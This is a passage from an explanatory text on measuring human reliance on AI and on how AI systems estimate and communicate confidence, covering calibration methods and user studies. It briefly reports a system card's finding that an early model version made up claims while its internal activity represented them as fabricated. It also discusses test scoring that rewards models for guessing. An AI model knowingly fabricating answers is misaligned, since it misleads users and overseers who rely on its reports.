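With design B, over-reliance falls from 80% to 50%, but the operator rejects 18 correct outputs instead of 2, and her d′ falls. She has become more wary and worse at telling correct outputs from wrong ones. She would have handled more outputs correctly, 80 in all, by accepting everything. A researcher who measured only over-reliance would still prefer design B.

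Design B prevents 6 wrong acceptances but causes 16 wrong rejections, so it is still the better design if a wrong acceptance is more than about 2.7 times as bad as a wrong rejection. Even then, if the operator kept her sensitivity from design A and became wary enough to accept only 10 wrong outputs, she would accept about 69 right ones instead of the 62 she accepts with design B.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) accordingly treats over-reliance as a criterion that is too lenient for the stakes. In the standard model, the criterion that minimises the expected cost is

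best c = (1 ÷ d′) × ln[(share of outputs that are wrong × cost of accepting a wrong one) ÷ (share that are right × cost of rejecting a right one)]

If the two errors are equally bad, the best criterion with design A is −1.24, close to the operator's actual −1.40. If accepting a wrong output is four times as bad as the other error, the best criterion is 0 and she is far too lenient.

Estimates of d′ are imprecise when the AI makes few errors. In the example, the difference of 0.36 between the designs is smaller than its standard error of about 0.54. A researcher would need roughly nine times as many cases for the difference to reach two standard errors. If an operator accepts every wrong output, z(F) is infinite. The usual remedy is to add one half to the number accepted and one to the total, so that 20 out of 20 becomes 20.5 out of 21.

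A high d′ also does not prove that an operator understands the AI. An expert could solve every case herself and accept only the outputs that match her answers. Her d′ would reflect her skill at the task, even if she could not predict which cases the AI would get wrong.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies signal detection theory to ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When people's first judgement differed from the AI's, they adopted right advice 34% of the time and rejected wrong advice 80% of the time. Those averages correspond to a d′ (the ability to tell right advice from wrong) of only about 0.4 and a criterion of about +0.6, where a positive value means a bias towards rejecting advice. Berger and colleagues conclude that people are too poor at telling right advice from wrong and also rely on AI too little, although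 the 80% rejection rate alone might look like good judgement.

A small overall gain can be equally misleading. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but their effect on how often people followed advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. When most of the advice in a study is right, following it more often increases appropriate reliance even if people get no better at telling right advice from wrong.

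### What misplaced reliance costs

Some mistakes in reliance cost very little. If an operator and an AI are equally likely to be right, it hardly matters whose answer she uses. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, therefore measure mistakes by their effect on the final score. They define a person's reliance level as the share of disagreements in which she follows the AI, and compare four expected scores:

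- R₀ is the score from always following the AI or always following the person, whichever is better.
- R is the score of an ideal decision-maker who uses all the available information to choose between them in each case.
- Rₘ is the best score that an ideal decision-maker could achieve while following the AI exactly as often as the person does.
- B is the person's actual score.

The difference between R and R₀ is the most that choosing case by case can add. Guo and colleagues express both losses as a fraction of it:

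reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) ÷ (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) ÷ (R − R₀)

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

Suppose an operator and an AI disagree about 40 scans, and one of them is right each time. The AI is right about 18 of the 20 clear scans but only 6 of the 20 blurred ones. Always following the AI gives 24 correct answers, so R₀ is 24. An ideal decision-maker would follow the AI on the clear scans and the operator on the blurred ones, which gives 18 + 14 = 32 correct answers. The operator follows the AI on 15 scans of each kind and can expect 22 correct answers. The best expected score for someone who follows the AI 30 times is 28. The operator's reliance loss is therefore (32 − 28) ÷ (32 − 24) = 0.5, and her discrimination loss is (28 − 22) ÷ (32 − 24) = 0.75.

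Telling her to rely on the AI less could lower her score. If she followed it on 10 scans of each kind, her reliance level would be ideal and her reliance loss would be zero, but her expected score would fall to 20. As long as she cannot tell which scans the AI reads well, she can expect to score higher by following it than by using her own judgement. She needs to learn that it does badly on blurred scans.

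Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI's help. Explanations had not improved the results, and the original researchers suspected over-reliance. People did follow the AI too often, but this caused little loss. Most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, people predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. Those who made their own prediction first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss.

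The hardest part of the method is estimating the ideal score. If every case is unique, a researcher who estimates it from the outcomes can set it impossibly high, and then blame poor discrimination for errors nobody could have avoided. Guo and colleagues also tried a more cautious estimate, which groups similar cases, and reached the same conclusions. Their framework assumes the final answer is either the person's or the AI's, so it doesn't fit someone who averages two numerical forecasts.

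### Measurement in practice

Many studies use much simpler measures. Wischnewski and colleagues surveyed 96 papers on attempts to calibrate trust in automated systems. The papers reported 40 online studies, 61 laboratory studies and no field studies, and only two papers concerned medicine. Researchers often gave students or other non-experts tasks that call for expertise, such as screening baggage.

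Researchers most often assessed calibration by checking whether people gave higher trust ratings to a more reliable system than to a less reliable one. Such a result shows that people noticed a difference, but they might still have trusted both systems too much. Other researchers calculated the correlation between trust and reliability, which can be high even when people overreact to every change. Eighteen papers compared behaviour with an ideal, which can reveal over-reliance, though not whether trust caused it. Wischnewski and colleagues conclude that measurement often limits what researchers can learn about an intervention's effects.

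*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, April 2026) suggests that practice has partly improved. It reviews 22 studies of decisions made with AI, most of them published since 2023. Twenty recorded people's answers before showing them the AI's advice, and ten reported RAIR. However, the review included only studies with objective measures of over-reliance, under-reliance or appropriate reliance, so it covers the more careful part of the field and cannot show how common such measures have become.

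Even these studies don't use a common set of measures. Thirteen reported over-reliance but only eight reported under-reliance, and design B would have looked like an improvement if only over-reliance had been reported. The review's list of measures includes neither d′ nor the two losses that Guo and colleagues defined. Researchers also use the same name for different quantities. Raees and Papangelis calculate over-reliance as a share of all initial disagreements, whereas the 80% for design A is a share of all wrong outputs. Their measure can fall because the AI makes fewer errors, even if people respond to each error as before.

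The choice of participants has improved less. Twenty of the 22 studies used lay people or crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI. Most measured single encounters rather than how reliance develops over time. Raees and Papangelis add that researchers have done little to measure appropriate reliance on generative AI. Its outputs often have no single right answer, and people can edit them instead of just accepting or rejecting them.

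## How an AI system estimates its own uncertainty

To decide which outputs to check, an operator needs to know how likely each one is to be right. A pilot study can only measure how often the system is right overall or in broad types of cases. A confidence score is meant to estimate how likely each individual output is to be right.

A score is worth showing only if it could change what she does. In the earlier example, where a check costs 1, an error costs 50 and a check catches 80% of errors, she should check any output with less than a 97.5% chance of being right. If the score always fell between 85% and 95%, she would check every output. The score must also be accurate enough to act on in the conditions where she works.

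### Calibrated confidence and discrimination

Confidence scores are calibrated if they match observed accuracy. Discrimination is how well the scores separate right outputs from wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen right output has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1 means perfect separation.

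Consider again the aid that is right in 98% of 900 ordinary cases and 60% of 100 unusual ones, or 94.2% overall. Its designers could score its outputs in several ways:

| Score in ordinary cases | Score in unusual cases | Calibrated? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94.2% | 94.2% | Yes | 0.50 |
| 60% | 20% | No | 0.81 |
| 98% | 60% | Yes | 0.81 |

The constant score of 94.2% is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which outputs to check. The scores of 60% and 20% are far too low, but an operator with time for 100 checks could use them to find the 100 cases that contain 40 of the 58 errors. Anyone with a record of the results could also correct these scores by replacing 60% with 98% and 20% with 60%. No such correction would help with the constant score, because it is the same for right and wrong outputs.

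### Expected calibration error

Researchers often summarise calibration as the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort outputs into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more outputs:

ECE = Σ (outputs in bin ÷ all outputs) × |average confidence in bin − accuracy in bin|

Here is an example with 1,000 outputs in three bins:

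| Confidence | Outputs | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 70% | 200 | 60% | 75% | 15 points |
| 70% to 90% | 300 | 80% | 80% | 0 points |
| 90% to 100% | 500 | 96% | 90% | 6 points |

The ECE is (0.2 × 15) + (0.3 × 0) + (0.5 × 6) = 6 percentage points. But the result depends on the choice of bins. Average confidence and overall accuracy are both 84% in this example, so putting all the outputs in one bin would give an ECE of zero. The constant score of 94.2% also has an ECE of zero.

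Partly because of the problem with bins, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, rely mainly on the Brier score, which needs none:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Here p is the confidence in an output, and y is 1 if the output is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower Brier score is better, and on average a forecaster gets the best score by reporting its true estimate. The Brier score also reflects discrimination. For the three ways of scoring the aid, the Brier score is 0.055 with constant confidence, 0.188 with confidences of 60% and 20%, and 0.042 with confidences of 98% and 60%.

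### Temperature scaling

A neural network that classifies images usually computes a raw score, z, for each possible answer. A formula called softmax then turns the raw scores into probabilities that add up to 100%, and designers often present the largest as the system's confidence. In 2017, Chuan Guo and colleagues found that modern networks of this kind were more accurate than older ones but also more overconfident. They showed that a simple correction, temperature scaling, worked well. It divides every raw score by the same number, the temperature T:

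probability of answer i = exp(zᵢ ÷ T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ ÷ T)

If two possible answers have raw scores of 3 and 0, the first has a probability of 95% when T is 1 and 82% when T is 2. Developers choose the T that makes the probabilities best fit the known answers in cases they kept out of training.

The correction never changes which answer has the highest probability, so the system is as accurate as before. With only two possible answers, it also keeps cases in the same order of confidence, so it cannot improve discrimination.

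### Noisy cases and unfamiliar cases

Another method is to train several networks separately, for example from different random starting points, and average their probabilities. Such a group is called an ensemble. The amount of disagreement within it is informative too. Suppose five networks estimate the chance that a scan shows cancer:

| | Five estimates | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred scan from a familiar machine | 48%, 52%, 50%, 49%, 51% | 50% |
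| Clear scan from an unfamiliar machine | 95%, 10%, 80%, 20%, 45% | 50% |

The networks' average prediction is the same for both scans, but the reasons for uncertainty differ. Each network is uncertain about the blurred scan because the image does not contain enough information to settle the question. Their predictions for the clear scan differ because their training gave them little basis for judging scans of that kind.

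Statisticians call uncertainty due to noisy or ambiguous cases aleatoric, and uncertainty due to a lack of knowledge epistemic. More training data reduces only epistemic uncertainty. An operator may need to respond differently to each. For example, a radiologist could repeat a blurred scan, but repeating a scan on a machine unfamiliar to the software would not help the software read it. She can't tell which problem she has from a confidence score of 50% alone.

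Ensembles can miss unfamiliar cases, because networks that learned from the same data may all make the same mistake. A more direct approach is to measure how far a new case is from the training data. The network represents each image as a list of numbers, and the system compares the new image's list with those of the training images. A large distance suggests that the case is unfamiliar.

*Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI* (Tomsett, Preece and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the value and limits of this approach with an imagined military analyst whose software identifies types of enemy vehicle. When the enemy introduces a new camouflage pattern, the software reports high epistemic uncertainty because its training images contained nothing similar. This warns the analyst not to rely on its answer.

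In another case, the software has wrongly learned to identify vehicles by their camouflage. A vehicle of one type appears in a pattern that the software associates with another type. The pattern is familiar, so a measure of distance could easily miss the error. The analyst discovers it because an explanation highlights the camouflage, and she knows that the enemy uses the same patterns on different vehicles.

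Distance is also only as reliable as the network's representation of the image. If the network has learned to ignore the feature that makes a case unusual, the case may look close to the training data.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers, and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. For a guarantee of at least 90%, the simplest version works as follows:

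1. Developers set aside, say, 99 cases with known answers that they did not use for training.
2. For each case, they subtract the probability that the system gave to the right answer from 1. A large result means that the right answer surprised the system.
3. They sort the 99 results and take the 90th smallest as a cut-off. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For each new case, the system lists every answer whose probability is at least 1 − 0.85, or 15%.

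With n cases and a target of 1 − α, the cut-off is the result in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, counting from the smallest. With 99 cases and a 90% target, this is the 90th result. If a new case comes from the same source as the other 99, its result is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no larger than the cut-off, in which case the set includes the right answer.

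This holds even if the system's probabilities are badly calibrated. A poor system will have to list more answers to reach 90%, and longer lists are less useful.

The guarantee applies to the method over many cases and does not give the chance that a particular set contains the right answer. A method with 90% coverage might include the right answer in 840 of 900 ordinary cases (93%) but only 60 of 100 unusual ones. Sets with only one answer can also be less reliable than the overall coverage suggests, though an operator might well assume they are the safest. If 60 of 100 sets contain one answer and 9 of those are wrong, while only 1 of the other 40 misses the right answer, coverage is 90% overall but 85% for the single-answer sets.

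Developers can guarantee 90% coverage for unusual cases as a group by calculating a separate cut-off for them. To do so, they must be able to recognise those cases in advance and have enough of them with known answers.

The guarantee also doesn't account for how serious an omission is. Suppose the system gives a lump a 70% chance of being a cyst, a 20% chance of being a benign tumour and a 10% chance of being cancer. With a threshold of 15%, the set leaves out cancer, the possibility a doctor would most want to rule out.

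### Why confidence fails under distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases developers used to build and test a system and the cases it processes in use. It can happen when a hospital buys a new scanner or an enemy repaints its vehicles.

Some shifts change only the mix of cases. If the aid moves to a hospital where half the cases are unusual, its accuracy falls from 94.2% to 79%. The constant score of 94.2% is then about 15 points too high, and the coverage of the conformal method in the example falls from 90% to about 77%. Scores of 98% for ordinary cases and 60% for unusual ones remain calibrated, because the aid's accuracy on each kind of case has not changed. Scores with good discrimination can therefore stay calibrated when the mix changes.

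It offers no such protection when the system becomes less reliable in a given kind of case. If the new scanner reduces accuracy in ordinary cases from 98% to 80%, a score of 98% is wrong, even if it was accurate before. Temperature scaling does not help, because developers chose the temperature using scans from the old machine. The conformal guarantee no longer applies either, because the new cases do not come from the same source as the 99 cases used to set the cut-off.

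Confidence may even be high because a case is unfamiliar. A network that distinguishes two types of vehicle must divide a probability of 100% between them, even when it receives a picture of a third type. Its scores depend on which side of a learned boundary the picture falls and how far it is from that boundary. An unfamiliar picture may be far from the boundary, so the network may assign one type a probability close to 100% although it saw nothing like the picture in training.

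Operators most need a confidence score in unfamiliar conditions, because in familiar ones they can rely on their experience of how often the system has been right. In the military coalitions that Tomsett and colleagues describe, an analyst may have to use a partner's software without having trained with it. The data change during the operation, there is little time to label new examples, and an adversary may be trying to mislead the software. Developers therefore need to test confidence scores on data from new places and conditions, as well as on held-out cases from the original source.

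### Confidence in language models

Uncertainty is harder to estimate for language models because one answer can contain several claims, some much more certain than others. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) groups the methods for estimating a language model's confidence by whether they use the probabilities of its words, the similarity of repeated answers or the model's own statements about its confidence.

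A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for each. For a word made of several tokens, Villavicencio and colleagues average the logarithms of the probabilities and convert the average back into a probability. If a word has three tokens with probabilities of 90%, 80% and 50%, the result is the cube root of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 71%. The remaining 29% is the word's uncertainty.

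Token probabilities require little extra computation because the model already calculates them, and they can show exactly which word is in doubt. But they measure how predictable the wording is, not whether the claim is true. If a fact can be phrased in several good ways, each phrasing may have a low probability even when all the likely phrasings state the same fact. Many companies also don't give users access to these probabilities, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite evidence that training on human feedback distorts them.

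A developer can measure agreement by asking the model the same question several times. If eight of ten answers have the same meaning, the confidence is 80%. Grouping answers by meaning reduces the effect of differences in wording. This method doesn't require access to the model's internal calculations, but generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, and a model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it all ten times.

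The easiest way to estimate a model's confidence is to ask it for a percentage. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), which argues for a different kind of model, points out that this percentage is more generated text. The model's training text contains many examples of people expressing confidence, but much less information about how often they were right. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, state nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are correct. A measure based on their token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones much better.

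A model's internal activity may indicate its accuracy better than its stated confidence does. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) finds a well-calibrated signal of accuracy in the internal activity of the models it studies. This signal is almost unrelated to the pattern of activity that determines the percentage confidence they state. Adjusting that pattern to match the accuracy signal made the stated confidence much better calibrated.

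Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes conversations in which an early version of the model made something up while its internal activity represented the claim as fabricated. Researchers found this by using a second AI system to translate that activity into words. They mostly chose conversations that their monitoring had already flagged, so the examples do not show how often this happens.

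### The incentive to guess

*Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an OpenAI paper by Adam Kalai and colleagues, offers one reason why language models give confident wrong answers. Developers train and compare models using tests that count only correct answers. On such a test, "I don't know" earns no more than a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

Suppose two models can each correctly answer 80 of 100 questions and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. One answers "I don't know" to the other 20 and scores 80. The other guesses and can expect to score 85, with 15 wrong answers. A leaderboard that reports only accuracy ranks the second model higher.

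A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses k points and abstaining earns nothing, a model with probability p of being right can expect p − (1 − p) × k points from answering. It should answer only if

p > k ÷ (1 + k)

If a test has no penalty for wrong answers, any chance of being right justifies an answer. A penalty of 1 point raises the confidence needed to 50%, and a penalty of 9 points raises it to 90%. Kalai and colleagues propose stating this threshold in the test's instructions so that a model can adjust to it.

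Such a test rewards a model for abstaining when its answer is likely to be wrong, but it cannot by itself enable the model to identify those cases. A model that assigns the same confidence to right and wrong answers would have to answer every question or none.

### How well current models know when they are wrong

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests models on factual questions and subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, with no penalty for abstaining. Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest setting, has the best net score, 67, and the highest accuracy, 79%, so it answers about 12% of the questions wrongly. These are more than half of the questions it does not get right, and it abstains or answers in part on the rest.

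For Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, that share is only 4%, the lowest of any model. But their net scores are no higher than 64, so they can be right on at most about two-thirds of the questions. They give far fewer wrong answers than Fable 5.2, but also fewer right ones.

Which is better depends on how much harm an error does. If a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as a right one does good, and nobody checks the answers, Fable 5.2's answers to 100 questions have a net value of 79 − (12 × 10) = −41, so the user would be better off without them.

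These figures do not show that Fable 5.2 is badly calibrated. It answers about 91% of the questions and gets about 87% of those right. A model that correctly put its confidence at 87% for each answer would produce the same totals, and it would be right to answer under a scoring rule that favours answering when confidence is above 50%. The rate of wrong answers depends on how willing a model is to answer as well as how well it recognises its errors.

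In Anthropic's results on the public questions from AA-Omniscience, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than the earlier Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score of 0.57, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was slightly lower than Mythos 5's, but the difference was within the margin of error. In signal detection theory, this looks more like a change of criterion than an improvement in sensitivity.

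To measure calibration, researchers have to ask a model to state its confidence as a number. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for a percentage confidence with each answer. Guessing at random among the four options and stating 25% would give a Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better). Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with 0.103, but five models did worse than random guessing. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, with 0.367, although it was among the newest Google models tested. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

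Some of the questions were impossible to answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The better models usually gave 25% confidence on these, which suggests that they could recognise a pure guess. They were slightly underconfident, because they guessed right more than a quarter of the time. All the models in the study are older than Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4.

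Harder problems produced much worse calibration in August 2026, when Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsettled conjectures from geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. The model was to include only those that it thought it was at least 50% likely to settle. It gave a probability for each and then tried to solve them all. After the researchers removed 13 that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained:

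| Stated probability | Conjectures | Average stated probability | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (4.8%) |
| 60% to 69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5.3%) |
| 70% to 79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (17.6%) |
| 80% to 89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (37.5%) |
| 90% to 99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The model solved nine open conjectures, which is impressive, but its stated probabilities implied that it would solve about 54. Those probabilities were very poorly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 51 percentage points. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% every time.

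Keeping only the problems with high estimates probably made the overconfidence look worse, because it favours problems whose chances the model has overestimated. The study also cannot show how accurate the model's estimates are below 50%.

The probabilities were still useful for ranking, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved 24% of the conjectures to which it gave at least a 75% chance (4 of 17), compared with 7% of the others (5 of 70). A mathematician with limited time would do well to start with the conjectures given high probabilities, as long as she did not expect the model to solve most of them.

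## What people do with the confidence they are shown

A confidence score can improve a decision only if the operator acts on it in the right cases. Some early evidence from aviation suggests that operators can do this. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with an aid that helped them detect and handle icing. Half the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half saw its confidence update as they flew.

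Pilots who saw the aid's changing confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. But according to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), a common strategy among these pilots was to reject all low-confidence advice, including advice that was right.

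### More caution without better judgement

Tatasciore and colleagues tested confidence labels on 131 students who chose between two uninhabited vehicles for each of 200 missions. An aid recommended one of the vehicles and was right 75% of the time. About half the students also saw each recommendation labelled "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They had learned, correctly, that recommendations with these labels were right 90% and 60% of the time.

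| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students without labels | 88% | 73% | 1.99 |
| Students with labels | 89% | 72% | 1.98 |
| – "highly confident" advice | 91% | 64% | 1.80 |
| – "somewhat confident" advice | 87% | 74% | 1.87 |

The students used the labels, because they rejected more of the "somewhat confident" advice, whether it was right or wrong. But they were no better overall at telling right advice from wrong. They were also too cautious with the "highly confident" advice. The rates in the table imply that they judged about 88% of it correctly, whereas accepting all of it would have been right 90% of the time.

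The labels could not have helped the students much, because they could often check the advice for themselves. In practice missions without the aid, they had chosen the right vehicle about 83% of the time. A confidence score should help more when the operator has little other information, which may be one reason the pilots benefited and the students did not.

### Shared weak spots

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* that a confidence score can guide when people rely on an AI without improving their decisions. They asked 72 people to predict whether individuals in US census data earned more than $50,000 a year, from eight facts such as age, education and occupation. After 20 practice cases, participants made their own prediction for each of 40 more, then chose between it and the AI's. Half of the participants also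 saw how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar individuals.

Without the score, participants used the AI's prediction about equally often whatever its confidence. With the score, they used it more often when its confidence was above 80%, even if they had to choose whether to use the prediction before seeing it. In the terms used earlier, the score improved the resolution of their reliance.

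Yet their final predictions were no more accurate than those of participants who didn't see the score. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this was because the AI and the participants found the same cases difficult. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own, and the AI was right 75% of the time. When the AI's confidence was high, participants usually agreed with it already. The AI was more accurate than they were at every level of confidence, so their own judgment was no better even when its confidence was low.

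An invented example shows how much this matters. Two people are each right in 70% of cases, and each works with an AI that has high confidence in half the cases:

| | AI | Person with the same weak spots | Person with different weak spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI's confidence is high | 95% | 85% | 60% |
| Accuracy when the AI's confidence is low | 60% | 55% | 80% |
| Overall accuracy alone | 77.5% | 70% | 70% |
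| Accuracy when following the AI only if its confidence is high | – | 75% | 87.5% |

The person whose weak spots differ from the AI's does ten points better than the AI alone by using the confidence score. The person who shares the AI's weak spots uses the score in the same way but does 2.5 points worse than the AI alone, and would do better to follow the AI every time. A more accurate score would not change this.

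Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants an advantage over the AI by showing them each individual's marital status and withholding it from the AI. This made no significant difference to how much the confidence score helped. Marital status may have added too little information to matter, since the AI was right 83% of the time without it and 84% with it.

People and AI systems can answer more accurately together than separately when they have different weak spots. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced players who teamed up with AI systems in a trivia tournament, on questions written so that people and AI would struggle with different things. Each team gave an answer, saw answers from two AI systems with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, a randomly chosen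 AI's answers 59.4%, and the teams' final answers 81.7%.

The confidence scores contributed little to this gain. Players cited them in only 2.2% of the decisions that the researchers coded from recordings, and when they did, they were right just 52.3% of the time. Different people had built the AI systems, so a score of 90% from one did not mean the same as 90% from another.

Players paid much more attention to whether an AI agreed with them or with the other AI. This usually served them well, but when one AI agreed with a team's wrong first answer, the team failed to switch to the right answer 64.5% of the time.

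### When a calibrated score points the wrong way

*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Nina Corvelo Benz and Manuel Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) argues that a calibrated score may not be enough, even when the operator knows things that the AI does not. It shows that a rational person may sometimes need to put more trust in lower-confidence predictions, and is unlikely to discover this.

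Suppose an AI estimates each patient's chance of having a disease, and a doctor forms her own impression before she sees the estimate:

| | AI's estimate is 40% | AI's estimate is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor is worried | 34 of 40 are ill (85%) | 56 of 80 are ill (70%) |
| Doctor is not worried | 6 of 60 are ill (10%) | 4 of 20 are ill (20%) |
| All patients | 40 of 100 are ill (40%) | 60 of 100 are ill (60%) |

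The AI's estimates are perfectly calibrated, as the bottom row shows. But among the patients who worry the doctor, those with the lower estimate are more likely to be ill. This could happen if the AI's estimate and the doctor's worry are often based on the same symptom. Her worry may then add little to a high estimate, because the AI has already taken that symptom into account, but if the estimate is low, it may mean that she has noticed something serious that the AI missed.

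If the treatment is worth giving only when the chance of illness is above 80%, the doctor should treat the worrying patients with an estimate of 40% and not those with an estimate of 60%, which few doctors would think to do.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose taking the person's own confidence into account when calibrating the score. In the example, the doctor would then see 85%, 70%, 20% or 10%, and could safely treat a higher number as a higher risk. For this, developers need records of what doctors thought before they saw the AI's estimate, and hospitals may not keep them.

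### Learning to correct a bad score

The confidence scores in these experiments on vehicles and incomes were accurate, but many real scores are overconfident. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested whether people can learn to correct for this. Its 200 participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, then saw which colour an AI had judged more common and how confident it was. They said whether they thought the AI was right and immediately found out whether they had judged correctly. Each participant did this 50 times in about nine minutes.

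There were in fact equal numbers of dots in each colour, so watching the animation did not help. The experimenters made the AI "right" half the time, and participants could do better than chance only by learning how its confidence related to its accuracy. Each saw one of four patterns:

| Pattern | Best rule for accepting the AI's answer | Accuracy in first 10 trials | Accuracy in last 10 trials |
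|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Confidence above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | Confidence above about 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | Confidence above about 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Confidence below 50% | 42% | 69% |

Participants using the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten trials but only 19% in the last ten. They still accepted 92% of its right answers in the last ten, so they had learned to discount its confidence rather than just becoming more suspicious of everything.

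The reversed pattern was much harder to learn. Participants began below chance because they assumed, reasonably, that high confidence was a good sign. In this group, 44% did not learn it, meaning they were right on no more than 60% of the last 20 trials. In the other three groups, fewer than 15% failed to learn.

Li and Steyvers explain these results with a model in which a person's view of the AI depends on two numbers:

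ln[v ÷ (1 − v)] = b + w × ln[c ÷ (1 − c)]

Here c is the AI's stated confidence and v is the chance that the person thinks the AI is right. Her baseline trust, b, raises or lowers v at every level of confidence. Her sensitivity to confidence, w, is how much a higher c raises v. If w is zero, she ignores the AI's stated confidence, and if w is negative, she treats high confidence as a bad sign.

After each trial, she compares what happened with what she expected. If g is 1 when the AI was right and 0 when it was wrong, the two numbers change as follows:

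change in b = (learning rate for b) × (g − v)

change in w = (learning rate for w) × (g − v) × ln[c ÷ (1 − c)]

The learning rates can depend on whether the AI was right or wrong. On average, participants started with b at about 0.60 and w at about 0.69, so they would give the AI a 65% chance of being right when its confidence was 50%, and an 89% chance when it was 90%. If the AI then makes an error at 90% confidence, the average learning rates after errors in the overconfident group (0.46 for b and 0.05 for w) reduce b to 0.19 and w to 0.59. The person would now give the AI a 55% chance of being right at 50% confidence, and an 82% chance at 90%.

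By the end, b had fallen to −1.9 in the overconfident group and risen to 2.5 in the underconfident group, while w had risen to between 2.7 and 2.9 in both. Participants in these two groups had learned how far off the scores were and that differences between them were informative. In the reversed group, w ended at an average of −2.15 among those who learned and 0.01 among those who did not. Those who did not learn had stopped treating high confidence as a good sign but had not started treating it as a bad one.

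These results fit the earlier point that poor calibration is easier to correct than poor discrimination. Li and Steyvers suggest that if people can make the correction themselves, developers could accept worse calibration in return for other benefits such as accuracy. But their participants got immediate feedback on every trial, which few jobs offer. A radiologist who clears an image may not learn for months or years that she missed a cancer.

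Errors were also far more common than in most real systems. Each participant saw about 25 in nine minutes, while an operator whose aid is right 94.2% of the time would need about 430 cases to see as many. The AI's confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, and an ideal observer could have used it to judge 97% of the answers correctly. Confidence scores in real systems are usually much less informative, which makes any pattern in them harder to learn. Where feedback is slow or errors are rare, it makes more sense for developers to correct the scores once than for every operator to learn the correction, and perhaps learn it again after a software update.

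### Doubt expressed in words

Language models more often express doubt in words than in numbers. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested such wording on 404 people answering medical questions. When a model's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants had less confidence in the system and agreed with it less often, and their own answers were more accurate. Kim and colleagues attribute the improvement to participants accepting fewer of the model's wrong answers, although participants still accepted some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

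Small differences in wording can matter a great deal. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, measured how often people relied on answers that began in different ways:

| Opening words | Relied on |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

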